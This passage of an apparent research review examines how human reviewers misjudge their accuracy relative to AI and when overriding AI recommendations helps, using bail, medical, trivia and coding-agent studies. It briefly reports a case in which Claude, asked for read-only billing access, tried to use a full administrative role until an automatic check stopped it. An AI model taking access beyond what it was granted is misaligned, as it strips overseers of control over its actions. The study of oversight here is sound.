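Even if reviewers rank themselves lower on hard cases, they may be right to do so. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients in steps, asking for information and ordering tests. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the system's and physicians' scores on two sets of simulated cases. The complex cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the physicians could consult textbooks and online references. Without references, they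 diagnosed 22% of the complex cases correctly.

| | AI | Physicians | Physicians' actual lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | −33 points |
| Complex cases | 83% | 36% | −47 points |

The AI did about equally well on both sets, while the physicians did worse on the complex cases. A physician who ranked themselves lower against the AI on complex cases would therefore be right about the direction, though they could still misjudge the size of the gap. Suppose a physician believes they are 5 points ahead of the AI on typical cases and 20 points behind on complex ones. These beliefs follow the easy–hard pattern, but the physician overplaces themselves on both sets, by 38 points on the typical cases and 27 on the complex ones. Someone who looked only at the physician's beliefs might mistake their considerable overconfidence on complex cases for a lack of confidence.

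That physician is hypothetical, because the scores measure how physicians performed, not how they ranked themselves. The study also compared the AI only with individual physicians, not with teams of specialists, who might do much better on complex cases. The two sets of cases came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only reason for the larger gap.

How a physician compares with an AI also depends heavily on which AI they work with and which cases they see. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes another study, in which an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases under emergency-room conditions, compared with 55% for physicians. That gap is 12 points, compared with 33 in the earlier study. A physician who assumed that the gap in one study also held in the other would misjudge their ability relative to the AI.

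Reviewers can also be wrong to rank themselves below the AI on hard cases. The fact-checkers studied by Agarwal and colleagues, who could search the web, were right more often than not on statements where the AI could offer no help. A benefits officer with private information about a claim may likewise be able to judge it better than the AI, however hard it seems. If the officer ranked themselves below the AI on that claim, this would be underplacement.

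### What a decisive test would have to measure

A proper test of the easy–hard pattern would need each reviewer's estimates of their own score and the AI's score on the same batches of cases, both actual scores, and a measure of difficulty that did not depend on how well the reviewer thought they had done. The trivia experiment collected both estimates but sorted them by participants' estimates of their own scores. Dreyfuss and Raux had an independent measure of difficulty, but their participants did not rate themselves.

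Difficulty would have to be measured separately for people and for the AI. The next table shows why, using batches of ten cases on which the reviewer and the AI each get either 9 or 1 right. It gives the misplacement of two reviewers, calculated from the estimates used above. The first reviewer infers the AI's score from their own experience, as in Moore and Healy's model, and the second always expects the AI to get 8 right.

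| Batch | Reviewer's score / AI's score | Infers AI's score from own experience | Always expects the AI to get 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 9 / 9 | +1.33 | −0.33 |
| Hard for both | 1 / 1 | −1.33 | −5.67 |
| Easy for the reviewer, hard for the AI | 9 / 1 | −6.67 | −8.33 |
| Hard for the reviewer, easy for the AI | 1 / 9 | +6.67 | +2.33 |

When cases are hard for only the reviewer or only the AI, both reviewers make large errors in the same direction, so researchers can learn little from these batches about how each reviewer thinks. Cases that are easy for both the reviewer and the AI are more useful, because one reviewer overestimates their ability relative to the AI and the other underestimates it. Researchers could also compare how much each reviewer's believed lead over the AI falls between easy and hard batches. It falls by 2.67 points for the first reviewer and 5.33 for the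 second.

An AI that is about as accurate on hard cases as on easy ones, like Microsoft's, would mostly produce batches of the first and last kinds. In this example, both reviewers would then overplace themselves on the cases they find hard. Moore and Healy found the opposite with students, even though the first reviewer reasons exactly as their theory predicts. Researchers who tested only one strong AI might wrongly conclude that the theory doesn't apply to AI.

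The wording of the question matters too. *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (2025), which replicates an earlier experiment on how people rank themselves against each other, warns that a simple choice between "above" and "below" the median can make reasonable people look overconfident. The same could happen if an employer asked reviewers whether they were better than the AI. Suppose 50 of 100 reviewers are better. All 50 finish the year without a complaint, but so do 20 of the others. Each of the 70 with a clean record has a 71% chance of being better than the AI and can reasonably answer yes, although 20 of them are wrong. If the employer instead asked for the probability of being better, the 70 would say 71% and the remaining 30 would say 0%. The average would be 50%, which matches the share who are better.

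Researchers also can't infer beliefs from choices alone. The same paper notes that people may bet on their own performance because they like being in control, not because they expect to win. Reviewers might override an AI for the same reason. Paying reviewers for accurate estimates would help, if the payment covered estimates of their own scores as well as the AI's.

To find out what difference AI makes, the researchers could give every reviewer the same recommendations but tell half the reviewers that a colleague produced them. They would also have to ask reviewers beforehand for their opinion of AI. If that opinion predicted how highly reviewers rated the AI on every batch, the result would support the general-belief view. The researchers should also tell some reviewers how hard each batch is before they start, because Moore and Healy's theory predicts smaller errors when people expect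 the difficulty.

Finally, reviewers would have to record their own answer to each case before seeing the AI's recommendation and deciding whether to override it. If they correctly estimated that the AI was much better than they were on hard batches but still made many harmful overrides there, that would support the third view, that reviewers give their own evidence too much weight.

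## How misjudged standing changes override decisions and what the errors cost

A reviewer's wrong belief about their standing relative to the AI does harm only when it leads them to choose the wrong answer. In the benefits office, each claim ends in payment or refusal, so whenever the officer and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. We can therefore work out when overriding the AI improves decisions and how much harm a mistaken belief does.

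### When an override pays

Let p be the share of claims of a certain kind that the officer would decide correctly alone, and q the share that the AI gets right. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so the officer is no more likely to be wrong on the claims that the AI gets wrong. The officer is then right and the AI wrong on a share p(1 − q) of claims, while the AI is right and the officer wrong on a share q(1 − p). When the two disagree:

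chance that the reviewer is right = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

When the officer and the AI disagree, overriding produces more correct answers than accepting if the officer's chance of being right is above one half. This happens exactly when p(1 − q) is larger than q(1 − p). These expressions equal p − pq and q − pq, so the officer's accuracy, p, must be higher than the AI's, q. The officer only needs to know which accuracy is higher, not the precise value of either.

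Suppose the officer gets 90% of easy claims right and the AI gets 95%. When they disagree, the officer is right with probability 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or 0.32, and should accept the AI's recommendation. But an officer who thinks the AI gets only 85% right will estimate that probability as 0.61 and override. On hard claims, suppose the officer gets 60% right and the AI gets 55%. The officer should then override, but will accept the recommendation if they think the AI gets 70% right.

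| | Easy claims | Hard claims |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's accuracy | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| AI's accuracy: believed / actual | 0.85 / 0.95 | 0.70 / 0.55 |
| Officer's chance of being right in a disagreement: believed / actual | 0.61 / 0.32 | 0.39 / 0.55 |
| What the officer does | Overrides | Accepts |
| Disagreements per 1,000 claims | 140 | 490 |
| Of these, correct if the officer overrides | 45 | 270 |
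| Of these, correct if the officer accepts | 95 | 220 |
| Correct answers lost per 1,000 claims | 50 | 50 |

The difficulty view predicts these errors. The officer overplaces themselves by 10 percentage points on the easy claims and underplaces themselves by 15 on the hard ones, yet loses 50 correct answers on each set. The loss depends on the actual gap in accuracy, which is 5 points in both cases, not on the size of the misjudgement. An officer who thought the AI got only 60% of the easy claims right would still lose 50.

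Misjudging the gap between reviewer and AI doesn't harm override decisions if the reviewer still knows which of them is better. Underplacement therefore does harm only where the reviewer is better than the AI. In Microsoft's diagnosis study, the AI did far better than physicians on complex cases. A physician who thought the gap was even wider would underplace themselves, but would lose nothing by accepting the AI's diagnosis every time. If AI systems overtake reviewers on more kinds of case, underplacement will do less harm and overplacement will do more.

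An office is also more likely to notice harmful overrides than missed ones. On the easy claims, its records would show 140 overrides, and later appeals or audits might find that 95 were wrong. On the hard claims, the records would show that the officer agreed with the AI all 1,000 times. Nobody could identify the 270 missed overrides unless the officer had written down an answer before seeing the recommendation.

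### Shared errors and confidence in particular cases

An officer and an AI that read the same faulty records will often make the same mistakes. Suppose both are right on 88% of the easy claims, instead of the 85.5% expected if their errors were independent, while the officer alone is right on 2% and the AI alone on 7%. Disagreements then fall from 140 to 90 per 1,000 claims, and the officer is right in 22% of them instead of 32%.

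But overriding every time still loses 50 correct answers, because the difference between those two shares is always p − q. Shared errors change how often the officer and the AI disagree and how sure the officer should be about who is right, but they don't change who is more likely to be right. The officer can't average a decision to pay with a decision to refuse, so shared errors cause less trouble here than in the earlier example of estimating earnings, where the officer averaged two figures and counted the same evidence twice.

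Confidence in particular cases matters more. Suppose half of the easy claims come from employers the officer knows well. The officer gets 98% of those right and 82% of the rest, which averages to 90%, while the AI gets 95% of both kinds right. If the officer overrides the AI only on claims from familiar employers, they will get 965 of 1,000 claims right, compared with 950 for the AI alone and 900 for the officer alone. A reviewer who is less accurate overall can therefore improve on the AI's results, but only if they can tell which cases they are better at. An officer who felt equally sure about every claim, and overrode the AI whenever they disagreed, would get 900 right.

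When a question has more than two possible answers, the reviewer and the AI can both be wrong, so the reviewer's answer can be the better choice even if it has less than a 50% chance of being right.

### Whether reviewers act on what they believe about themselves

In these examples, the officer's belief about who is more accurate fully determines whether the officer overrides the AI. Real reviewers may be less consistent. An officer who overrode a random half of the disagreements on easy claims would lose 25 correct answers instead of 50.

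The lie-detection experiment by Loconte and colleagues offers some evidence of how closely behaviour follows belief. After judging ten statements, participants rated their own performance against the AI's on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher numbers favoured themselves. Those who had worked with an AI that was 89% accurate gave an average rating of 5.95, slightly above the midpoint of 5.5, even though people are generally poor at detecting lies and the researchers kept only participants who could recall the AI's accuracy. Those who had worked with an AI that was 54% accurate averaged 6.51.

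Participants who rated themselves higher relative to the AI tended to depart further from its verdicts, but the correlation was 0.34, which accounts for only about 12% of the variation. The researchers asked for the ratings after the task, so some participants may have rated themselves highly because they had often disagreed with the AI.

Participants lost accuracy by departing from the AI's verdicts when the AI was good. Accuracy was measured as how often a true statement was rated more truthful than a lie, with guessing giving 0.50. The accurate AI scored 0.90 on its own, while participants who saw its verdicts scored 0.76. The weak AI scored 0.54, and participants who saw its verdicts scored 0.57, not a significant difference. Participants did not judge the statements before seeing the AI's verdict, so there is no way to tell which departures replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

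In one experiment from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 master's students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing piece of a pattern. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. In the 206 trials where the student's first answer differed from the AI's, students switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was 1 and 35.9% when it was 5. Each extra point of confidence reduced the odds of switching by about 42%, after the researchers adjusted for whether either answer was right.

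This analysis was exploratory, used a small sample, and concerns students' confidence in a single answer, not beliefs about their ability relative to the AI. But the researchers had told every student that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so a student who was more confident in an answer had more reason to think it better than the AI's. Switching less often when confident makes sense if confidence is a good guide to accuracy.

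The students gained little from being selective, however. The percentages in the paper imply that the AI was right in 108 of the 206 disagreements. The students ended up with the right answer in 103, so they would have done slightly better by switching to the AI's answer every time. The AI was advertised as 76% accurate but was right in only about half of these disagreements, partly because the researchers had favoured hard puzzles.

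Experts did far better in the trivia matches that Gor, Sung and colleagues describe in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026). The 23 experienced players formed nine teams, and each team picked two AI agents from a pool of 16. On one type of question, the players agreed on an answer, then saw the agents' answers, explanations and confidence scores before giving a final answer. The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for a randomly chosen agent and 81.7% for the players' final answers. Even if a team had ignored its own answer and always known which agent to believe, it would have reached only 77.6%.

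In the published figures, teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer (a harmful override) in 3.7% of opportunities, and gave up their own correct answer for a wrong one (a missed override) in 1.5%. Harmful overrides were much more common when one of the agents made the same mistake as the team. Teams then rejected the other agent's correct answer 60.7% of the time.

Trivia teams of middling skill struck the best balance between keeping their own answers and accepting those of AI agents. Some of the strongest teams kept their own answers too often, and some weaker ones gave theirs up too easily. Gor and colleagues suggest that expertise made the strong teams overconfident in their first answers, but players never estimated their own scores or the agents'. A strong team could have correctly judged its overall ability relative to the agents and still given its own evidence too much weight on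 particular questions.

Teams also had to decide how much to trust an agent before seeing its answer. On another type of question, an agent could answer without asking the players, unless the team had muted it for the rest of the game. The researchers estimate that muting agents raised the scores of eight of the nine teams. The exception was a strong team that muted its agents too readily. But teams chose the best moment to mute only 9% of the time. They muted too late in 73% of cases, which gave the agent time to lose points, and too early in 18%.

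In the trivia study, teams became better over successive rounds at adopting correct AI answers and at choosing between agents that disagreed, especially on the hardest questions. This is evidence that people can learn to use AI well where they most need it, but it doesn't show whether the players ranked themselves lower on hard questions than on easy ones.

### Overrides by judges, merchants and programmers

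Outside the laboratory, it is often hard to tell whether an override was right. If a judge releases a defendant before trial and the defendant commits a crime, the mistake is plain, but if the judge detains the defendant, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail decisions in a large city on the US East Coast, where the courts assigned judges to cases almost at random. An algorithm scored the risk that each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Across 37,855 cases, 62 judges overrode 18% of the recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

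The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many of the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again if released. They could estimate this because some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, which shows roughly how such defendants behave when free. The comparison separates skill from leniency, because a judge who agreed with the algorithm about who was riskier, but wanted to release more people, would do exactly as well as the algorithm.

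Judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The judges who beat the algorithm and those who did worse overrode at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, so a court could not have identified its best judges from override rates alone. Years of experience didn't distinguish the two groups either.

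Most of the judges thus behaved as if they overrated their ability relative to the algorithm's. But Angelova and colleagues asked them which facts they considered, not how accurate they thought they or the algorithm were. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites several studies in which judges often overrode recommendations, and notes that researchers have only recently begun to isolate the reasons.

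In retail, the value of overriding depends on the product. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), by Kesavan and Kushwaha, reports an experiment at a car parts retailer where merchants could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profits overall. Merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, probably because it had less sales history for newer products, but worse on mature and declining ones. The company could therefore have gained by allowing overrides only on growing products. A merchant who believed they were better than the tool, or worse than it, across the whole catalogue would have been wrong about some products.

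Programmers now review AI on a much larger scale, because coding agents ask them to approve plans, commands and finished code. The AI company Anthropic has studied how people supervise its agent, Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped checking each action in advance and started watching for trouble instead. If so, approval rates alone would be a poor measure of how much they deferred.

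For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 18,000 coding sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted agents in 4.5% of turns but pushed back in 45.7%, often by correcting the agent or reporting that something had failed. These users were early adopters who worked on public projects, so others may behave differently. Pushback also includes more than overrides, since a programmer who reports that the code crashed has learned something new and hasn't necessarily preferred their own judgement to the agent's.

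This field evidence doesn't test the easy–hard pattern, because none of it divides cases by how difficult they were for the reviewer. Angelova and colleagues divided defendants by risk and by the seriousness of the charge, but the decision about a defendant with a very high risk score may be easy. Kesavan and Kushwaha divided products by life-cycle stage, which probably reflects difficulty for the tool more than for the merchant. The data on coding agents divide users by experience and sessions by who wrote the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) adds that researchers know little about whether programmers who check an agent's code thoroughly are just as careful when they approve its actions.

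### Other reasons to override or accept

Reviewers may accept a recommendation to save effort. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act, but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. If they approved requests because they thought the agent was better than them, they would probably reject fewer of its plans. Most requests are probably harmless, and there can be hundreds in a day, so reading each one takes time and seldom changes the outcome.

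The habit is dangerous when a request is harmful. In an experiment for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent, and at some point each saw a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers probably didn't lower their opinion of their own ability that much in one sitting, so fatigue or habit explains the decline better than underplacement. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was replacing these requests with an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects.

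Liability can have the same effect. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a recommendation as a default with a penalty for departing from it, as when a judge hesitates to release someone whom an algorithm has rated as high-risk. Suppose the benefits officer's manager punishes a wrong override twice as severely as a wrong acceptance. The officer then benefits from overriding only if their chance of being right is above two-thirds, since a one-third chance of the double penalty equals a two-thirds chance of the single one. On the hard claims above, the officer's chance is 0.55, so even an officer who knows exactly how good they and the AI are would accept every recommendation. The office would lose the same 50 correct answers as it would through underplacement.

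Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright argues that the results are consistent with judges feeling safer taking a risk when an algorithm has endorsed it. Such judges may follow the algorithm without believing it is more accurate than they are.

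Organisations most hope that reviewers will override an algorithm because they have private information, and the best judges in Angelova and colleagues' study seem to have had it. The researchers modelled each group's decisions using only the facts available to both the judges and the algorithm. The best judges were more accurate than the model of their decisions, so they must have made good use of other information. The other judges were less accurate than the model of theirs. They had access to the same kinds of extra information but used it badly, for instance by giving too much weight to an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Private information can therefore make reviewers feel justified in overriding without improving the override.

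Reviewers may also disagree with an AI about which mistakes are worse. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses a randomised trial of a risk assessment tool for bail hearings. When the judge and the tool disagreed, the tool tended to recommend the harsher option. Some judges may have thought they could identify dangerous defendants better than the tool, but others may have agreed with it about the danger and thought needless detention was the worse mistake.

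The lie-detection experiment shows a similar imbalance. On a 100-point scale, participants moved the AI's verdicts an average of 19 points towards "true" when it had called a statement a lie, but only 5 points towards "lie" when it had called a statement true. Overplacement alone would not explain this difference, which also remained after Loconte and colleagues accounted for how participants rated themselves against the AI. People may assume that others usually tell the truth, or feel that a false accusation is worse than believing a lie.

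Several of these causes can operate at once, and an override looks the same whichever of them produced it. Reviewers may also override because they give their own evidence too much weight. Researchers can distinguish some of the causes by changing one at a time, such as the number of cases a reviewer must handle or the penalty for a wrong override, and asking reviewers to estimate their own accuracy and the AI's.

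### When a more accurate AI has different aims

The override rule assumes that the reviewer and the AI have the same task. This was nearly true for the bail judges. The law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct, which the algorithm also predicted, so their lower accuracy was a good reason to defer. Angelova and colleagues point out that in sentencing, judges may pursue several aims, but algorithms often cover only some of them. A judge could be worse than such an algorithm at predicting new crimes and still be right to reject the sentence it suggests.

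Suppose an agency wants to limit overpayments and builds an AI that recommends refusal unless a claimant is at least 80% likely to be eligible. The officer believes that refusing an eligible claimant is as bad as paying an ineligible one, and would therefore pay anyone who is more than 50% likely to be eligible. The AI puts a claimant's chance at 70% and recommends refusal. The officer can accept that this estimate is better than any they could make, and by their own standard they should still pay. (Whether the officer or the agency should set the standard is a question about authority, and neither side's accuracy can answer it.)

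The decision is harder when the reviewer can't tell whether the AI's aims differ from their own. On the easy claims, the officer gets 90% right and the AI got 95% right in past tests. Let d be the chance that the AI's recommendation on a new claim serves another aim. If that aim always makes the recommendation wrong, the AI's accuracy is 0.95 × (1 − d), which falls below the officer's 0.90 once d exceeds about 5%. If it makes the recommendation wrong only half the time, d has to exceed about 11%. The threshold is higher when the AI has a bigger lead. If the officer got only 60% right, d would have to exceed about 37%, even if the other aim always led to a wrong answer.

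This calculation treats all wrong answers as equally bad, but an AI that pursues the wrong aim may do much more damage than one that makes an ordinary mistake. Anthropic describes a case in which staff asked Claude for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. The company's automatic check stopped it. A programmer who knew much less than Claude about cloud computing could also have refused, because they only had to see that the role went beyond what they had asked for. The person who gives an instruction has private information about what it covers, however skilled the AI is at carrying it out.

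Doubt about an AI's aims justifies an override only as far as evidence supports it, such as a request that exceeds the instructions or errors that all favour the same side. If the AI was in fact pursuing the right aim, an officer who overrode it because of such doubt in every disagreement on the easy claims would go back to getting 90% of them right instead of 95%.

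## Why working alongside an AI does not teach reviewers their standing

After a year of working with an AI, a benefits officer has seen thousands of its recommendations but can still be mistaken about whether they or the AI is more accurate. The officer never learns how some of the decisions turned out, and the results they do see often reflect both their own judgement and the AI's.

### A doctor who learns only from biopsies

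In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023), de Véricourt and Gurkan modelled how hidden results affect what people learn about a machine. In their example, a doctor forms a view on whether each patient needs a biopsy, sees the machine's recommendation, then decides. The machine is either good enough that the doctor should always follow it when they disagree, or poor enough that the doctor never should. The doctor doesn't know which, but has a belief about how likely it is to be the better kind.

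The doctor finds out whether the machine was right only by doing the biopsy. They then update their belief about the machine by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Without a biopsy, the belief stays the same. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the doctor judges 75% of patients correctly, while a better machine would judge 90% correctly and a worse one 60%, whether or not the patient has cancer. One patient in five has cancer, and the doctor does a biopsy if the chance of cancer seems to be at least 20%. The doctor should follow the machine if they believe it is more than 50% likely to be the better kind, and follow their own view if they believe it is less likely than that. Each biopsy that shows the machine was right multiplies the odds that it is the better kind by 1.5 (0.9 / 0.6),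 and each one that shows it was wrong multiplies them by 0.25 (0.1 / 0.4).

The table follows six patients. The machine is in fact the better kind, and the doctor starts with a belief of 60%.

| Patient | Machine recommends | Doctor's own view | Decision | Truth | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biopsy | Biopsy | Biopsy | Cancer | 69% |
| 2 | No biopsy | Biopsy | No biopsy | No cancer (hidden) | 69% |
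| 3 | Biopsy | No biopsy | Biopsy | No cancer | 36% |
| 4 | Biopsy | No biopsy | No biopsy | Cancer (hidden) | 36% |
| 5 | No biopsy | Biopsy | Biopsy | No cancer | 46% |
| 6 | Biopsy | Biopsy | Biopsy | Cancer | 56% |

The machine was right about five of the six patients and the doctor about three, yet the doctor ends up slightly less convinced that the machine is better. If the doctor had known all six results, their belief that the machine is better would have risen to 74%. The doctor overrode the machine on the fourth patient and missed a cancer, but this did not affect the doctor's belief because no biopsy revealed the mistake.

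Doctors can sometimes learn from an override whether the machine was right. For the fifth patient, the doctor also overrode the machine, this time by doing a biopsy it had advised against, and the biopsy showed that the machine had been right. When no biopsy is done, the doctor doesn't get that result, whether he accepted the machine's advice against one, as with the second patient, or overrode its advice to do one.

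### Beliefs that never settle or settle on the wrong answer

More patients might not solve the problem. Suppose the doctor follows the better machine for 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have cancer. It correctly recommends a biopsy for 180 of them and wrongly recommends one for 80 healthy patients. One false alarm outweighs about three correct recommendations, and the doctor sees only 2.25 for each false alarm, so the belief falls. The best evidence for the machine is that it correctly advises against a biopsy for 720 of the other 740 patients, but the doctor never finds out that it was right about them.

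Once the belief drops below 50%, the doctor goes back to relying on their own judgment. They then biopsy some patients against the machine's advice, and most of those biopsies show that the machine was right. The belief rises, the doctor starts following the machine again, and the cycle repeats. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that the cycle never ends if few enough cases need action.

Reviewers can also make the opposite error and come to believe that a worse machine is better than they are. Suppose 80% of a surgeon's patients need an operation, and the surgeon operates when a patient's chance of needing it seems to be at least 80%. The accuracies are the same as before. If the surgeon follows the worse machine for 1,000 patients, 480 operations turn out to be necessary and 80 unnecessary. Seeing six correct recommendations for each mistake, the surgeon becomes more and more convinced that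 the machine is better. The surgeon doesn't learn that another 320 patients needed an operation and didn't get one. A surgeon who happened to see several of the machine's mistakes early on would instead return to their own judgement and could discover that the machine is worse.

De Véricourt and Gurkan compare this behaviour with two simpler policies, always following one's own view and always following the machine. The table shows what the person ends up believing under each. The 28% and 70% limits come from the invented accuracies.

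| Kind of machine and share of cases needing action | Always follows own view | Always follows the machine | Follows whichever seems better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better machine, below 28% | Learns the truth | Wrongly decides it is worse | Never settles |
| Better machine, above 28% | Learns the truth | Learns the truth | Learns the truth |
| Worse machine, below 70% | Learns the truth | Learns the truth | Learns the truth |
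| Worse machine, above 70% | Learns the truth | Wrongly decides it is better | May settle on either answer |

Only people who always follow their own view are certain to learn the truth. They choose cases independently of the machine, so they check some of its recommendations to act and some of its recommendations not to act. People who always follow the machine check only its recommendations to act, so they can end up with a less accurate belief than if they had occasionally overridden it.

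Mistrust can change these results by misleading reviewers or by helping them reach the right conclusion. If the doctor counted each of the better machine's mistakes as three, they would eventually become certain that the machine was worse, whereas a surgeon who counted each of the worse machine's mistakes as two would always find out that it was worse.

The doctor could also learn from patients who had no biopsy. A better machine would recommend biopsies for 26% of patients and a worse one for 44%, so how often the machine recommends one is a clue. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that someone who gives such clues their full weight always learns the truth. In the biopsy example, about a fifth of that weight would be enough. But reviewers rarely know in advance how often a good or a bad AI would recommend action.

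The model makes learning easier than it usually is by assuming that the doctor knows their own accuracy and the two accuracies the machine might have. It also makes learning harder by leaving out later news of missed cancers, which real doctors often get. The argument is mathematical and doesn't show how real doctors behave. Still, it gives managers a reason to be careful about blaming persistent overrides on prejudice. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* points out that people may override a machine because their work gives them too little chance to learn how good it is.

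In a benefits office, officers might learn whether a decision was right mostly when claimants appeal against a refusal. If nobody rechecks the claims that the office has paid, an officer could learn a lot about the AI's mistaken refusals and almost nothing about its mistaken payments.

### Slow learning when nothing is hidden

Even people who see every result may learn slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 US adults did ten grammar checks, ten travel-planning problems and ten questions about images, with the order of the three tasks varying between participants. For each question, they chose whether to answer it themselves or let an AI answer, without seeing the AI's answer first. Whichever they chose, they then saw the AI's answer and the correct one. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time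 on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on images.

After each answer, participants estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right. The researchers compared each change in this estimate with the change that Bayes' rule prescribes:

change = (result − current estimate) / (strength of initial belief + number of answers seen)

The result is 100 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The strength of the initial belief is the number of earlier answers it counts as. The researchers inferred this strength by asking participants what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong.

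Suppose someone starts with an estimate that the AI is right 70% of the time, held as firmly as if they had already seen nine answers. If the AI's first answer is wrong, Bayes' rule lowers the estimate by 70 / 10, or 7 points. Participants moved only about 52% as far, or 3.6 points in this example. If the AI got three of ten answers right, Bayes' rule would lower the estimate to 49%, but someone learning at the participants' rate would still be at 59%. The 52% figure comes from fewer than half of the trials, because many participants gave inconsistent answers about how they would react. Looser rules for including trials gave similar figures, between 47% and 49%. Errors in measuring how firmly people held their initial beliefs may have made them seem to learn more slowly than they did.

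Participants also carried beliefs from one task to the next. Those who ended a task with an estimate 10 points higher started the next one 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict, since a system that does one task well may do another well too. Some of the carry-over may also reflect lasting differences in how much people trust machines. But participants expected more of the AI after a task on which it had been more accurate, and the researchers had varied the task order, so experience must have played a part.

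These beliefs affected whether participants delegated to the AI. With self-confidence held constant, believing the AI to be 10 points more accurate raised the odds of delegating by about 21%. With belief in the AI held constant, 10 more points of self-confidence lowered those odds by about 14%. An officer who had seen the AI do well on simple claims could therefore trust it too much at first on complicated ones and be slow to correct the mistake, even with a full record of its answers.

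### How joint work hides a person's own accuracy

To know their standing, reviewers also need to know how accurate they are without the AI, and they can't work that out from a joint score. Suppose the AI gets 15 of 20 claims right. One officer accepts every recommendation and scores 15. Another makes two helpful overrides and two harmful ones, and also scores 15. The first officer might have got 8 right alone, or 18. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) makes the same point about writing, where a novice with AI help can produce work that looks like an expert's.

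In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues asked 246 people to answer 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test using GPT-4o. Participants had to consult the AI at least once per question, and did not learn which answers were right. They averaged 12.98 correct answers, about 3.5 more than people in an earlier study who had worked without AI, but on average they believed they had got 16.50 right.

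Participants in a second experiment could earn a bonus for estimating their scores accurately. The 245 who used AI scored 13.31 and estimated 17.13, so the bonus did not remove the error, though it was only £0.50. Another 207 people answered the same questions without AI, scoring 9.71 and estimating 13.62. Both groups overestimated themselves by nearly 4 points, so AI raised scores but did not make people better at judging them. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* attributes the error to AI, but this comparison suggests that people would have made it anyway.

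In the first experiment, participants also estimated how they and the AI would each do alone, both before and after the 20 questions. These estimates show more directly how participants judged their standing relative to the AI. The actual score for people working alone comes from the earlier study, because these participants never worked without the AI.

| | Estimate before | Estimate after | Actual |
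|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 11.64 | 11.61 | 9.45 |
| AI alone | 16.54 | 17.74 | 13.65 |
| Person's lead over the AI | −4.90 | −6.13 | −4.20 |
| Misplacement | −0.70 | −1.93 | |

After people had answered twenty questions with the AI, their estimates of their own ability had barely changed and were still about 2 points too high. They had also overestimated the AI at the start, and their estimates of it rose further. As a result, on average they slightly underestimated their standing relative to the AI before the task and underestimated it by nearly 2 points afterwards. They weren't shown the correct answers, so the AI's results can't have justified their higher opinion of it. About 59% of participants described relying heavily on the AI, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer, which would have given them little chance to notice its mistakes.

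This calculation is rough. The estimates of the AI's score vary more than is possible on a 20-point scale, so some participants must have entered numbers above 20, which inflates the averages. But the estimates also rose by 1.2 and 1.7 points in the two groups where the variation looks normal.

Fernandes and colleagues found that participants who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. But practice with AI doesn't always make people worse at judging themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, people who had used an AI underestimated their scores on a later test by 0.53 points out of 6, compared with 0.93 for people who had not, though the difference could be due to chance.

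### Whether experience could correct the error

If Moore and Healy's theory is right, people misjudge their standing because they reason sensibly from too little information, so they may have no faulty habit for experience to correct. That would explain why repetition did so little for the students who took 18 quizzes.

But if the error comes from a lack of information, supplying the information should reduce it. It did when Moore and Small told students the average score.

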